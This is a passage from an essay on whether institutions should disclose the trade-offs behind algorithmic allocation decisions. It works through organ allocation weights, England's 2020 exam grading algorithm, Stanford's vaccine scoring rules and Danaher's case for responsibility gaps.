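The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2000) gives a different reason for openness in *The Costs of Tragedy*. She distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She argues that facing the tragic question is valuable because it helps people design a society in which tragic choices arise less often.

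Scoring patients settles only the obvious question. Once patient A outscores patient B, the hospital can treat the case as finished. If its staff also ask the tragic question, they have a reason to record that B died for lack of an organ and to ask why there was only one. A yearly count of such deaths would help legislators decide how much to spend on finding donors. Nussbaum's argument therefore supports disclosing the conflict and its toll across the whole system to people who can change the conditions, but it gives no particular reason to publish w.

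According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Nussbaum criticizes cost-benefit analysis but still wants decision-makers to use it to answer the obvious question. On this reading, she objects to how the method is practiced, because its users pay too little attention to avoiding tragic choices. This seems fair, but a practical objection is enough to justify counting the deaths. The case for reform also holds if the philosophers who deny genuine dilemmas are right, because someone who thinks the hospital did B no wrong can still want more livers to be available for transplant.

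### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, turned publicity into a procedure for health care. They started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about who should get treatment, and looked for a fair way to decide despite the disagreement. Their approach, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

- **Publicity.** The public can find out about decisions that limit care, directly or indirectly, and the reasons for them.
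- **Relevance.** The reasons explain how the provider is trying to meet a population's varied health needs within reasonable limits on resources.
- **Appeals and revision.** People can challenge decisions, and the provider can revise them.
- **Enforcement.** Some form of regulation ensures that the provider meets the other three conditions.

The requirement to publicize indirect limits presumably covers a budget that makes refusals inevitable, so it extends to first-order decisions. The first two conditions require disclosure of the rules. In practice, an appeal also requires disclosure about the individual case, because a patient cannot say what went wrong without knowing how the hospital decided her case.

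These conditions would rule out an age limit that nobody admits to, such as the one British dialysis doctors seem to have applied, and a model whose operators cannot explain its rankings. But a hospital could meet all four conditions with w = 0.7 or with w = 0.4. Patients like B would live under one weight and die under the other, and both results would count as fair. Daniels and Sabin can reply that there is no principle for choosing w that everyone accepts. That may be true, but then the fairness of the process alone has to justify the result.

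### Applying publicity to algorithms

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, starts from the premise that organizations owe the people subject to automated decisions a justification for the system's outputs. He argues that this justification should meet the standard of public reason. In Rawls's version, people justifying political power should appeal only to reasons they can reasonably expect every citizen to accept. By this standard, a hospital could not defend its weights by citing a religious doctrine about the worth of the young. But urgency and benefit are both acceptable public reasons, so the standard does not settle how to weigh them against each other. Binns's proposal is best read as a demand for rule-level disclosure because, although each affected person is entitled to hear the justification, it concerns the values behind the system.

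In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) criticize counterfactual explanations, a popular way of explaining an individual decision by describing a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. At w = 0.7, the hospital could tell B that she would have received the organ if her urgency score had been 0.69 instead of 0.5. This is true and specific to her, but it does not explain why urgency counts for so much. Loi and colleagues argue that such explanations risk misleading the public about a model's normative features, the value judgments built into it.

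They propose that organizations instead explain an algorithm as an intentional product, by stating the goal it serves and how well it achieves that goal. This rule-level disclosure can work even for a model that nobody can read, because designers can state and measure a goal without tracing each calculation. But a stated goal can hide a trade-off. A hospital might announce that its model maximizes years of life without mentioning that older patients rarely receive organs.

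In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests to decision-makers and adapt her conduct to their rules. She thinks this ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to leave. The right is to "rule-based normative and causal explanations", which cover why the rules are justified and how they produce decisions.

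The phrase "rule-based" suggests disclosing the rules, but the interest in self-advocacy seems to require more. Suppose the hospital calculated B's urgency from an outdated blood test. The published formula would not reveal the mistake. B would need to see her own inputs before the organ went to someone else.

These proposals are difficult to apply to complex models. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that it may be impossible to extract the explanations people want from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. The philosopher Seth Lazar sees the same difficulty as a problem with the systems. According to a summary by MINT Lab, he argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may prevent this.

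If Lazar is right, a hospital that cannot state how its model trades urgency against benefit has a strong reason not to use the model to rank patients, even if it would save more lives than a simple formula. Taylor's approach might allow the model, but it would still require some openness, because nobody outside the hospital can judge the outcomes unless it publishes who received organs and who died waiting.

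## The case for vague aims, and whether software permits them

Publicity requirements usually cover reasons as well as rules, and reasons are often harder to agree on. The members of a hospital committee may all want the same patient to get a liver and still disagree about why. If they had to publish one justification that everyone accepted, they might never settle on a rule. Some lawyers and policy scholars therefore defend leaving aims vague or unstated. Officials who hide tragic choices have an answer they keep secret, but a committee with a vague aim may have no answer to hide, because its members never worked one out.

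### Agreement without shared principles

The American law professor Cass Sunstein described this kind of settlement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People reach such an agreement when they accept a result, and perhaps a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on the fundamental principle behind it. In a legal dispute, people who cannot agree on an abstraction turn to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this promotes social stability and lets people with different convictions show each other respect, presumably because people can lose under a narrow ruling without being told that their deepest beliefs are false. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements also play a large role outside the courts, especially in democratic discussion.

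In the invented hospital, patient A is closer to death and patient B would gain more from the organ. Suppose one committee member thinks the patient closest to death has the strongest claim to treatment. Another wants to save as many years of life as possible but considers the benefit scores little better than guesses. Both vote for A because A is much sicker, and neither has to give up a principle. They then compare two more patients. C scores 0.8 for urgency and 0.2 for benefit, while D scores 0.5 for urgency and 0.9 for benefit, and both members prefer D.

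As before, A beats B only if the weight on urgency, w, is above about 0.56. C's lead over D is

0.3w − 0.7(1 − w) = w − 0.7

so D wins only if w is below 0.7. The committee's two decisions therefore fit any weight between 0.56 and 0.7, and the members can leave the matter there until a new case forces them to be more precise.

A committee that uses a formula can't put off deciding how much each aim counts. Suppose patient E scores 0.9 on the first aim and 0.2 on the second, and patient F scores 0.52 and 0.82. E ranks higher if the first aim's weight is above 0.62, and F ranks higher if it is below. Whoever programs the score has to pick a weight, and so decides between patients like E and F before the committee has considered such a case.

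Sunstein later argued, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), that people can write a constitution together because they agree on abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law", even though they disagree on much else. A hospital that promises to "balance urgency and benefit" has this kind of agreement.

A programmer can implement w = 0.6 even if each committee member accepts it for her own reasons, because the program needs only the number. But if the members agree only that the hospital should balance urgency and benefit, someone has to settle the particulars later, and a program that ranks patients automatically leaves nobody to do that.

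### Coyle on compromise and algorithms

Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, makes a similar point about government algorithms in her Brookings Institution essay *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. Many policies have no explicit aim because they began as compromises between people who wanted different things. Compromises, she writes, work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". But a machine-learning system, which learns patterns from past data, needs a precisely specified objective.

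One of Coyle's examples is an emergency loan program for businesses during the pandemic. Legislators can agree on who qualifies without deciding whether the program exists to save jobs or to lend to firms that will repay. She argues that somebody has to choose one of these aims, or give each a weight, before the decision can be automated. People can also agree on sentencing guidelines while disagreeing about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation.

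Coyle thinks some algorithms don't raise this problem. A bank and its customers both want to stop fraud, and a doctor and her patient both want an accurate diagnosis. But in most areas of public policy, interests compete, and people often distrust the institution that runs the algorithm. Coyle thinks governments should make their institutions trustworthy before they insist on transparent algorithms.

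Her loan example seems to prove less than she wants. If legislators have agreed that any firm with fewer than 250 employees and a 30 percent fall in sales qualifies, an ordinary program can apply those criteria without any objective. The same is true of a sentencing guideline that assigns a range of years to each offense. The government needs an objective only when it wants a model to work out the criteria, for instance by learning which firms are likely to repay. The pressure to be explicit about aims therefore comes from optimization, and a government can automate a great deal without it. Optimization may still be hard to resist if twice as many firms qualify as the government can fund, because the agreed criteria provide no way to choose among them.

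### The 2020 school grades

Coyle's main example comes from England. On March 18, 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The exams included GCSEs, which most pupils take at 16, and A levels, which universities use to select students. Each student was instead to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, as the exam regulator Ofqual explains in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

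Teachers submitted a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. According to FE Week's *Ofqual predicts slightly better GCSE and A level results* (2020), the teachers' grades were on average 12 percentage points better than the 2019 results at A level and 9 points better at GCSE. Ofqual said that results had never improved so much in a single year and that allowing the rise would undermine the value of the grades. It used an algorithm to lower the teachers' grades.

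Coyle reports that the algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's grades from previous years. In a simplified example, a school enters 20 pupils for A-level mathematics, and in a typical year its best pupil gets an A, the next four get Bs and the rest get lower grades. The algorithm assigns the same set of grades to this year's pupils in rank order. If the top pupil's teachers expect her to get an A*, the highest grade, she still gets an A, whatever the evidence about her own work. A university whose offer required an A* could then turn her away.

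On results day, August 13, Tes reported in *A levels 2020* that the process had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26 percent. The algorithm treated small classes differently because they had too few past results to be a reliable guide. Coyle points out that this spared affluent private schools, where small classes are common. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the algorithm. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

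Coyle argues that preventing grade inflation school by school conflicted with treating each pupil fairly, so injustice to some pupils was inevitable. The official aim of awarding the most likely grade concealed this conflict. A school's past results are a reasonable guide to how its pupils will do as a group, but a poor guide to how an unusually good pupil will do. In a normal year, exams provide direct evidence about that pupil. Without exams, the government could trust teachers and accept inflated grades, or rely on the school's record and limit the grades of its best pupils.

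Coyle writes that the government had not publicly stated its aim of preventing grade inflation. But Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) told schools to expect adjustments that would bring them all into line and keep grades comparable with other years. Ofqual also published a film and a factsheet about the model. Even so, the Royal Statistical Society complained about a lack of transparency, as Research Live reported in *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*. Schools knew that grades would come down, but a pupil at a school with weak past results may not have known that those results would limit her own grade.

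Coyle also says that the downgrading was worst in state schools in low-income areas. In *Annex Q* (2020), an appendix to the interim report, Ofqual found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups. At the top two grades, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students, and at lower grades it was larger for poorer ones. These averages weaken the claim that the algorithm systematically punished poor students. The more serious complaint was about outstanding pupils at schools with weak past results, and the averages cannot show what happened to them.

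This example may not support vague aims. Coyle herself suggests that statisticians might have warned about the consequences if the government had stated its objective, which is a reason to state the conflict early. A defender of vagueness could reply, probably correctly, that no warning would have made pupils accept the rule. But the pupils' complaint was fair, and under Luban's version of the publicity test, a rule that collapses because of a fair complaint is suspect.

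The government's final decision also disadvantaged people who had taken exams in earlier years, because they now had to compete with holders of more generous grades. But no one notified them of this loss, and they had no particular official to blame.

The backlash may have made later decisions less open. When the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, announced its review of the grading models, it worried that public bodies would avoid statistical models for fear of public anger. If those bodies return to individual discretion, they will face many of the same conflicts but keep fewer records of how they resolved them.

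### Measuring what each aim costs

In *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (Science, 2020), Coyle and Adrian Weller argue that the need for explicit objectives may expose trade-offs that policymakers previously left obscure. In the article's summary, they predict that the public may have to debate the weights themselves, and caution that technical methods of explaining a model will often help only if a trustworthy and accountable organization runs it. Coyle is warier in her Brookings essay, but there too she allows that openness about objectives, though uncomfortable, could eventually be healthy for democracy.

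Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are more enthusiastic. They start from the difficulty of proving that a person has discriminated, since an employer may lie about her reasons or not know them. If she used an algorithm, a court can examine what outcome the designers chose to predict, what information they supplied and how they trained the model. The court can also change one fact about an applicant and run the model again.

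Their example of a measurable trade-off is a college that wants both good grades and racial diversity. The college uses a model to predict each applicant's first-year grade point average (GPA), then ranks them within each racial group. Suppose it has three places. The applicants from one group have predicted averages of 3.8, 3.6 and 3.4, and those from the other have 3.5 and 3.1.

| Policy | Predicted GPAs of those admitted | Average |
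|---|---|---|
| Admit the top three overall | 3.8, 3.6, 3.5 | 3.63 |
| Admit at least two from the second group | 3.8, 3.5, 3.1 | 3.47 |

The extra place for the second group lowers average GPA by about 0.17 points. Repeating the calculation for every possible target gives a curve that shows how much of one aim the college gives up for the other. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the college still has to decide whether the trade-off is worth making.

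Measuring a trade-off sometimes shows that it is smaller than people thought. When Kleinberg and colleagues simulated admissions with data on a representative sample of American teenagers, an algorithm that used race could admit substantially more minority students at the same average GPA than one that ignored it. An algorithm that knows an applicant's race can adjust if the same school record predicts different college results in different groups. The work predates the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, so an American college could not simply adopt the method today. But the simulation suggests that some disputes about values stem partly from bad predictions.

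Sunstein co-wrote this paper, and it is consistent with his earlier work, because trustees who disagree about why diversity matters can still agree that a loss of 0.17 points is acceptable. But the number may make agreement harder, since a trustee who happily supported "a diverse and able class" now has to vote for a definite loss in either diversity or ability.

The strongest reply to her discomfort is that the vagueness also protected anyone in the admissions office who was biased. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that implicit bias has its greatest effect when decisions are unstructured. An official who can interpret "able" differently for each applicant can favor one group without anyone noticing, even the official.

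This transparency is not automatic. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organizations to store the training data and other components of their algorithms. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Government agencies often buy algorithms from companies that want to keep the details secret, so even the agency may be unable to trace the curve.

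### Whether the measured trade-off is the real one

The philosopher Sina Fazelpour thinks Kleinberg and colleagues expect too much from these measurements. In *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), he objects to the common assumption that a trade-off between two properties of a model is also a trade-off between the values those properties stand for.

He begins with what the mathematics does establish. Let L(h) be the error of a model h on past data, and let h* be the model with the least error. The set of accurate models contains every model for which

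L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that the designers will tolerate. A fairness requirement limits them to another set of models. If the two sets overlap, the designers can have a fair model at almost no cost in accuracy. They face a real sacrifice only if no accurate model meets the requirement, and they have to look for such a model before they can know that.

Even when the sets do not overlap, the model may be measuring the wrong thing. Fazelpour discusses a health care algorithm that used patients' medical spending to estimate how much care they needed, though spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. The model's accuracy at predicting spending would have conflicted with its fairness, but a better measure of need could have made the predictions both fairer and more useful to doctors.

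People also use models in ways that a test on past data does not capture. A doctor who understands a simple model may know when to overrule it, so she may make better decisions with it than with a more accurate model she cannot understand. A model's effects can also change over time. If a bank equalizes approval rates by lending to people who cannot repay, their defaults damage their credit records and may leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

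For these reasons, Fazelpour doubts that algorithms can "precisely quantify" trade-offs among society's goals. The 0.17 points in the college example are a difference in predicted first-year grades. They don't measure how much the students will learn or what they will do with their education. Kleinberg and colleagues can answer that they already want auditors to question the choice of outcome, as Fazelpour acknowledges. But he also demands evidence about how a model works together with the people who use it, which is much harder to collect.

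This objection is weaker when applied to a tragic trade-off. A better measure of urgency might show that patient B is sicker than the hospital thought, or that fewer pairs of patients present a conflict. But when two patients will die without a liver and the hospital has only one, it cannot save both, however good its measurements are.

Fazelpour also defends "constructive ambiguity", the deliberate use of vague terms to manage people with different interests. If a college leaves "good applicant" undefined, people with different ideas of merit can support the same admissions process and leave room for discretion in individual cases. He thinks this can contribute to trust and procedural fairness. The effect on trust is plausible, at least until the process attracts news coverage, but the effect on fairness is more doubtful because an applicant who does not know what "good" means cannot tell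 whether the college held her to the same standard as everyone else. In most of his practical proposals, Fazelpour asks organizations to document more of what they do, so his paper supports criticizing false precision more strongly than it supports vagueness.

### Programs that are uncertain about their aims

Coyle's argument assumes that designers must give a machine-learning system one exact objective. Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that designers should not do this for high-stakes decisions about people.

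He argues against objectives that produce a total order, a ranking in which, for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. Philosophers who study the value of populations have found sets of principles that seem compelling individually but together rank outcomes in a cycle. One principle implies that X is better than Y, another that Y is better than Z, and a third that Z is better than X, so no total order can satisfy all of them.

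Eckersley considers several ways to handle conflicting goals and finds them inadequate. Designers could train a system on people's choices instead of writing down an objective, but the choices would contain the same conflicts. They could set an exchange rate between the goals, but a rate between total and average well-being that seems sensible for today's population might make average well-being almost irrelevant in a much larger one. They could also give up one of the principles, which he considers irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to drop.

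Eckersley proposes building the uncertainty into the system. One method is a partial order, which allows the system to treat two outcomes as incomparable. He proves that a single uncertain comparison is never enough to escape a cycle. If only the comparison between Z and X is uncertain, X is still better than Y and Y is still better than Z. X must then be better than Z, so that comparison is not uncertain. At least two comparisons in the cycle must be left uncertain.

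The other method gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that X is better than Y. Any complete ranking still violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the chances of violating each principle must add up to at least 1, however the probabilities are assigned. With three principles, at least one of those chances is 1/3 or more, and with n principles, at least one is 1/n or more.

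These theorems do not show that the hospital's formula is incoherent. They concern populations, often of different sizes, while a score with a fixed w ranks patients without any cycle. Eckersley conjectures that similar results hold for conflicts between other goods, such as freedom and fairness. A simpler reason for the hospital to want uncertainty is that its committee has not agreed on w.

Eckersley's method fits that situation well. The committee's first two decisions ruled out weights below 0.56 and above 0.7. A programmer could have the system compare patients at every remaining weight and rank one above the other only if she scores higher at all of them. The system would then put A above B and D above C, as the committee did, and mark the choice between E and F as unresolved. This preserves what the committee agreed on without inventing a more detailed agreement.

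The hospital still has to decide what to do with the liver. Eckersley lists several options for an uncertain system, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a better alternative, but admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing would waste the organ. Choosing at random would create a lottery like Bobbitt's, but only for cases within the disputed range. If the system refers the case to a doctor, she has the discretion that Coyle and Fazelpour value.

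Referral works against openness, because the hardest choices then leave the least evidence. The hospital could avoid this by recording each referral and the doctor's reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues note that, with suitable regulation, an auditor could see exactly where people overrode an algorithm.

Software can therefore leave a conflict unsettled, but someone still has to enter precise limits on what is unsettled, here 0.56 and 0.7. Members of a human committee might not agree even on which cases are hard. The system also makes the conflict easier to see. A doctor who receives an "unresolved" result instead of a single confident score knows that the hospital has no agreed answer, and she can tell the patient's family.

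### Trade-offs that nobody wrote

A hospital can also end up with weights that no one chose. Suppose it trains a model on its doctors' past decisions, and half of the doctors in effect gave urgency a weight of 0.7 while the other half gave it 0.4. If the model learns the average, B beats A every time, as with the compromise weight discussed earlier, even though half of the doctors would have chosen A and none of them used the average.

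Eckersley's methods could preserve more of the disagreement. A model that outputs probabilities could give A about an even chance of being the right choice. The people who train it would also have to record their own uncertainty properly. Eckersley complains that when someone cannot say which of two actions is better, existing systems treat the answer as uninformative or as a sign that the actions are about equally good. They cannot record that the person feels torn between goals that cannot be traded against each other. Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, so unresolved conflicts could disappear in the same way.

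An explicit objective may reveal very little about such trade-offs. Developers can state exactly what they trained a model to optimize without knowing how it will treat a particular patient. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that nobody can, in general, determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so auditors have to run it. They can do this with invented patients, as in the earlier example of the hidden weight.

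The health care algorithm that Fazelpour discusses had a definite objective, predicting medical spending. Publishing that objective would have met Coyle's demand for precision, but Black patients would not have learned from it how the algorithm disadvantaged them. Finding that out required comparing spending with need.

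## The case for handing tragic choices to machines

Most people would call it a defect if nobody had chosen the weights in a hospital's model. Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, thinks it can be an advantage, because nobody then has to bear the burden of having made the choice. His argument rests on three claims:

1. Tragic choices are endemic to human life, and each leaves a moral remainder.
2. People cope with these choices by deluding themselves, by delegating or by taking responsibility. Each strategy has benefits and costs.
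3. Machines make delegation cheaper, so people have some reason to delegate more and to welcome the gaps in responsibility that result.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias first described the problem for machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's designers or owners responsible for its faults because they control how it works. That control weakens when the machine learns from experience. Matthias thought society must either accept harms that nobody answers for or give up these machines.

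Danaher reports that a European Commission study of driverless vehicles divides responsibility gaps more finely. There may be nobody to explain a harm, nobody to blame for it or nobody to pay compensation. There may also be nobody with a duty to prevent harm in the first place, or nobody who cultivates the habit of taking responsibility. A hospital could close some of these gaps and leave others open. For instance, it could explain to patient B's family why she ranked second and compensate them without blaming anyone.

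Danaher thinks most of the relief comes before the decision, when people can say that a choice is not theirs to make. If that is true, blaming them afterwards is illegitimate.

### Three ways to cope

Some people delude themselves that their choice involves no sacrifice. This spares them distress and endless second thoughts, but the illusion can collapse. Danaher counts the philosophical arguments against moral dilemmas as a sophisticated version of this strategy. Treating them this way assumes that the arguments are wrong.

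Delegating decisions can serve the public. Danaher borrows an example from Joseph Raz's theory of legal authority, in which two farmers agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what fairness requires. An arbitrator does the reasoning for them. If she only told them to divide the field fairly, they would still have to resolve their disagreement themselves.

People who take responsibility face the conflict and live with the result. Danaher admires this but thinks that people blame each other too quickly, especially when a choice had no good option. His table of benefits and costs comes to this:

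| Strategy | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion | Less stress; people stay optimistic and feel that they acted rightly | Rewards ignorance; fragile |
| Delegation | Less stress; moves the burden to someone better able to bear it | Moral agency weakens; the burden concentrates on particular people and institutions |
| Taking responsibility | Develops moral agency; accepts tragedy and compromise | Scapegoating; people bear more responsibility than they deserve; distress from excessive blame |

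A person who makes tragic choices for others suffers, while present-day machines feel no distress. Danaher's example is the moderators who review traumatizing posts for Facebook. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2022) extends the example to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage. But much of a moderator's distress comes from looking at the material, and she would feel it even if every decision were obvious. The example is therefore good evidence that machines can spare people disturbing work, but weaker evidence that they can spare people the burden of choosing.

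Danaher limits his proposal to tragic choices and to systems that people have grounds to trust. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions, and he admits that some designs increase the burden of tragic choices. Software for driverless cars is a plausible example. Few people would blame a driver for swerving the wrong way in the instant before a crash, but a programmer who settles the same question months earlier can't say she had no time to think.

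### Four objections and Danaher's replies

A lottery also spares people from choosing, and it doesn't require an intelligent machine. Danaher replies that computers can help run large lotteries, and that some decisions call for weighing many unequal considerations, such as how to divide money among hospitals. The second point is hard to reconcile with his definition of a tragic choice as a conflict that no decision can resolve. He can say that one value may outweigh another without cancelling it, but the more it outweighs the other, the less reason anyone has to avoid making the choice personally.

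The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegating removes any responsibility. In a version of his example, a hospital's managers let a machine allocate their budget, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible had they decided themselves, and he sees no reason why using a machine should change that. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not, as with the farmers and their arbitrator. He adds that people who recognize a choice as tragic should be slower to blame, and that perhaps nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

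That last answer undermines the case for machines. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, then a doctor who makes it herself doesn't either, so she doesn't need a machine. Danaher responds that people blame her anyway, and he hopes machines will break the habit. This is a prediction about how people will behave, so real cases can count against it.

Another worry is that companies will use machines to launder their own agency, as critics accused Facebook of doing. Danaher thinks that if a choice is truly tragic, nothing of equivalent value is lost when they do. He acknowledges that people might falsely claim a choice is tragic, so he wants them to discuss openly, before delegating it, whether it is and whether the benefits justify the loss of agency. For unexpected harms, he suggests social insurance funds that compensate victims without blaming anyone. These safeguards are sensible,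 but the organization that would escape blame also has the strongest motive to call its choice tragic. Even an honest claim of tragedy can excuse only the second-order decision. A health service that spent too little on finding donors can't excuse that by pointing out how hard it was to choose between A and B.

The last objection is that algorithms increase the burden of tragic choices because, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue, they make trade-offs more explicit. Danaher concedes that they can, but designers can also build opaque systems, which he thinks are sometimes better for tragic choices. He accepts that choosing between openness and relief from the burden is itself a kind of tragic choice.

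### Relief for the doctor and secrecy from the patient

Danaher's argument concerns the burden on whoever decides, not what the patient may know. Suppose the hospital publishes its formula with w = 0.7. A doctor telling B that B ranked second can truthfully deny having chosen between the two patients, so the doctor is relieved of the burden without any secrecy. A doctor who ranks patients herself and keeps her reasons private gives B no more information than an opaque program would, and still carries the whole burden.

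Opacity does relieve the committee that would otherwise have to set w. But there is less reason to spare the committee than the doctor, because the committee chooses a general rule, with time to think and colleagues to consult, while the doctor faces a dying patient. Opacity also prevents patients from checking the rule.

Danaher's own conditions also make the committee's relief hard to keep. He says people should delegate only when they are confident that a system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs. To be confident about an opaque model, the committee would have to test it on invented patients. If the tests show that the model usually ranks younger patients above sicker ones, the committee must approve that ranking or change it, and either way it makes the choice it hoped to avoid. Danaher could say that approving a pattern is easier than choosing between two people. That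 seems right, but the same is true of approving a published formula.

A gap may also leave nobody to acknowledge the loss. Williams thought less of a person who breaks a promise for good reason and feels no need to make amends. If everyone at the hospital believes the choice was not theirs, B's family may never hear from anyone who regrets it.

### Stanford's vaccine score

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine planned who would get its first round of 5,000 Covid-19 vaccine doses. Many of its more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, regularly treated Covid patients, but the plan included only seven residents, according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020).

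An algorithm had given each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with higher scores came first. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes a slide, confirmed by the hospital, that lists age, the prevalence of Covid-19 and state guidelines among the factors. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that employees earned points for being under 25 or over 65, and others based on infections and testing in their job or department. Most residents probably fell between those ages and earned no points for age. They also had no assigned location because they rotate between units, which a chief resident's email gave as another reason for their low ranking.

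Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm was a simple program. People wrote its rules by hand, without machine learning, as Ross and Brodwin (2020) point out in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. They also identify the choice underlying the score, which was whether to prevent deaths or infections. Stanford's formula seems to have favored preventing deaths.

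The two aims can conflict, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a 68-year-old doctor working from home has a 2 percent chance of infection and, if infected, a 1 percent chance of dying. A young resident has a 20 percent chance of infection and, if infected, a 0.02 percent chance of dying.

| | Chance of infection | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| Older doctor at home | 200 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
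| Resident on a Covid ward | 2,000 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 |

A dose given to the older doctor does five times as much to prevent deaths among staff, while a dose given to the resident does ten times as much to prevent infections, some of which would spread to patients. Stanford could therefore have made this choice in a defensible way. But experts told Ross and Brodwin that the score apparently ignored employees' actual exposure, so Stanford may have made a simple error as well as a trade-off.

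Stanford residents protested on December 18, the day vaccinations began. Tim Morrison, director of the ambulatory care team, told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". Officials called it a "very complex algorithm", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Scapegoating Algorithms*. In an email quoted by Michigan Public, one neurology resident answered that people make algorithms and that people had reviewed the results several times. After the protest, Stanford's leaders wrote to staff that they took "complete responsibility".

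The chief residents also wrote that leaders had known of the error since Tuesday and had decided not to fix it before Friday. The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, told The Stanford Daily that the lists were drafts for review that people had mistaken for final ones. The head of pediatrics, Mary Leonard, gave a third explanation, that the first 10,000 doses would have covered most residents but leaders had not noticed that age would push nearly all of them out of the first 5,000. A trial run would have revealed this. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, suggested to Ross and Brodwin that staff could have entered their own details to see where they ranked.

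Danaher could fairly reject this case as a test of his argument. Stanford did not establish that its score was reliable, and Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) reports that no residents helped design the allocation. Still, the case counts against his hope that using machines will end people's habit of blaming one another. The residents blamed people at once, and the leaders accepted the blame the same day. A model that had learned its own weights might have deflected that blame for longer. But officials called even a short list of handwritten rules very complex, so an organization can claim a responsibility gap where none exists.

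The University of California's hospital in San Francisco handled the same problem more openly. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that a committee of doctors, administrators and ethicists put everyone working in the highest-risk areas, including janitors, into one priority group. A surgical fellow there got one of the first appointments by lottery. The committee took responsibility for the groups, and because of the lottery no one had to rank colleagues at similar risk. This provided something close to the relief Danaher wants without obscuring how the choices were made.

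### Moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Danaher's summary, users of autonomous driving systems can take the blame for harm even though they had no say in the design, while the companies that own and control the technology escape it. He cites this as a reason not to rush to hold someone responsible.

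It is also the main objection to his proposal. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes Danaher's earlier argument that people want to punish somebody when a machine does harm, and may pick a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment. If so, a responsibility gap shifts blame to whoever is nearest. At the hospital, this would probably be the doctor who gives B's family the news. She could explain the ranking and direct them to the committee that set w if the formula were published, but she could do neither if the model were opaque. Elish's point therefore counts more heavily against hidden rules than against delegation. Danaher's insurance fund would compensate the family but would not help the doctor explain the decision to them.

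People can blame themselves unfairly too. In her Jotwell review, Crootof mentions an argument for leaving steering wheels out of fully autonomous cars, because an occupant might feel guilty for not intervening in a fatal crash even if no human could have reacted in time. She praises Danaher for questioning the assumption that responsibility is always good, but still expects to argue for closing accountability gaps.

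Whether there is any responsibility gap to welcome depends partly on what makes people responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon contrast two views and trace the dispute to a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson. On the first view, people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they controlled and knew. On the second, responsibility depends on the practice of holding people responsible, provided the reactions are fitting. Stanford's leaders were responsible on the first view because their organization wrote the rules and could have tested them. They were probably responsible on the second as well, since the residents' anger seems fitting.

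A hospital that uses a learned model has a better claim to a responsibility gap, because its staff may really not know how the model weighs urgency against benefit. But if they chose an opaque model to avoid knowing, their ignorance was under their control. Similarly, people don't usually excuse a drunk driver for slow reactions, because he chose to drink.

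## The case for partial disclosure

A hospital that understands its own scoring system still has to decide whom to tell about it. Supporters of partial disclosure argue that donors, patients and auditors need different information at different times, and that the hospital may withhold a fact from someone who has little need for it if disclosure would do real harm.

### Acoustic separation

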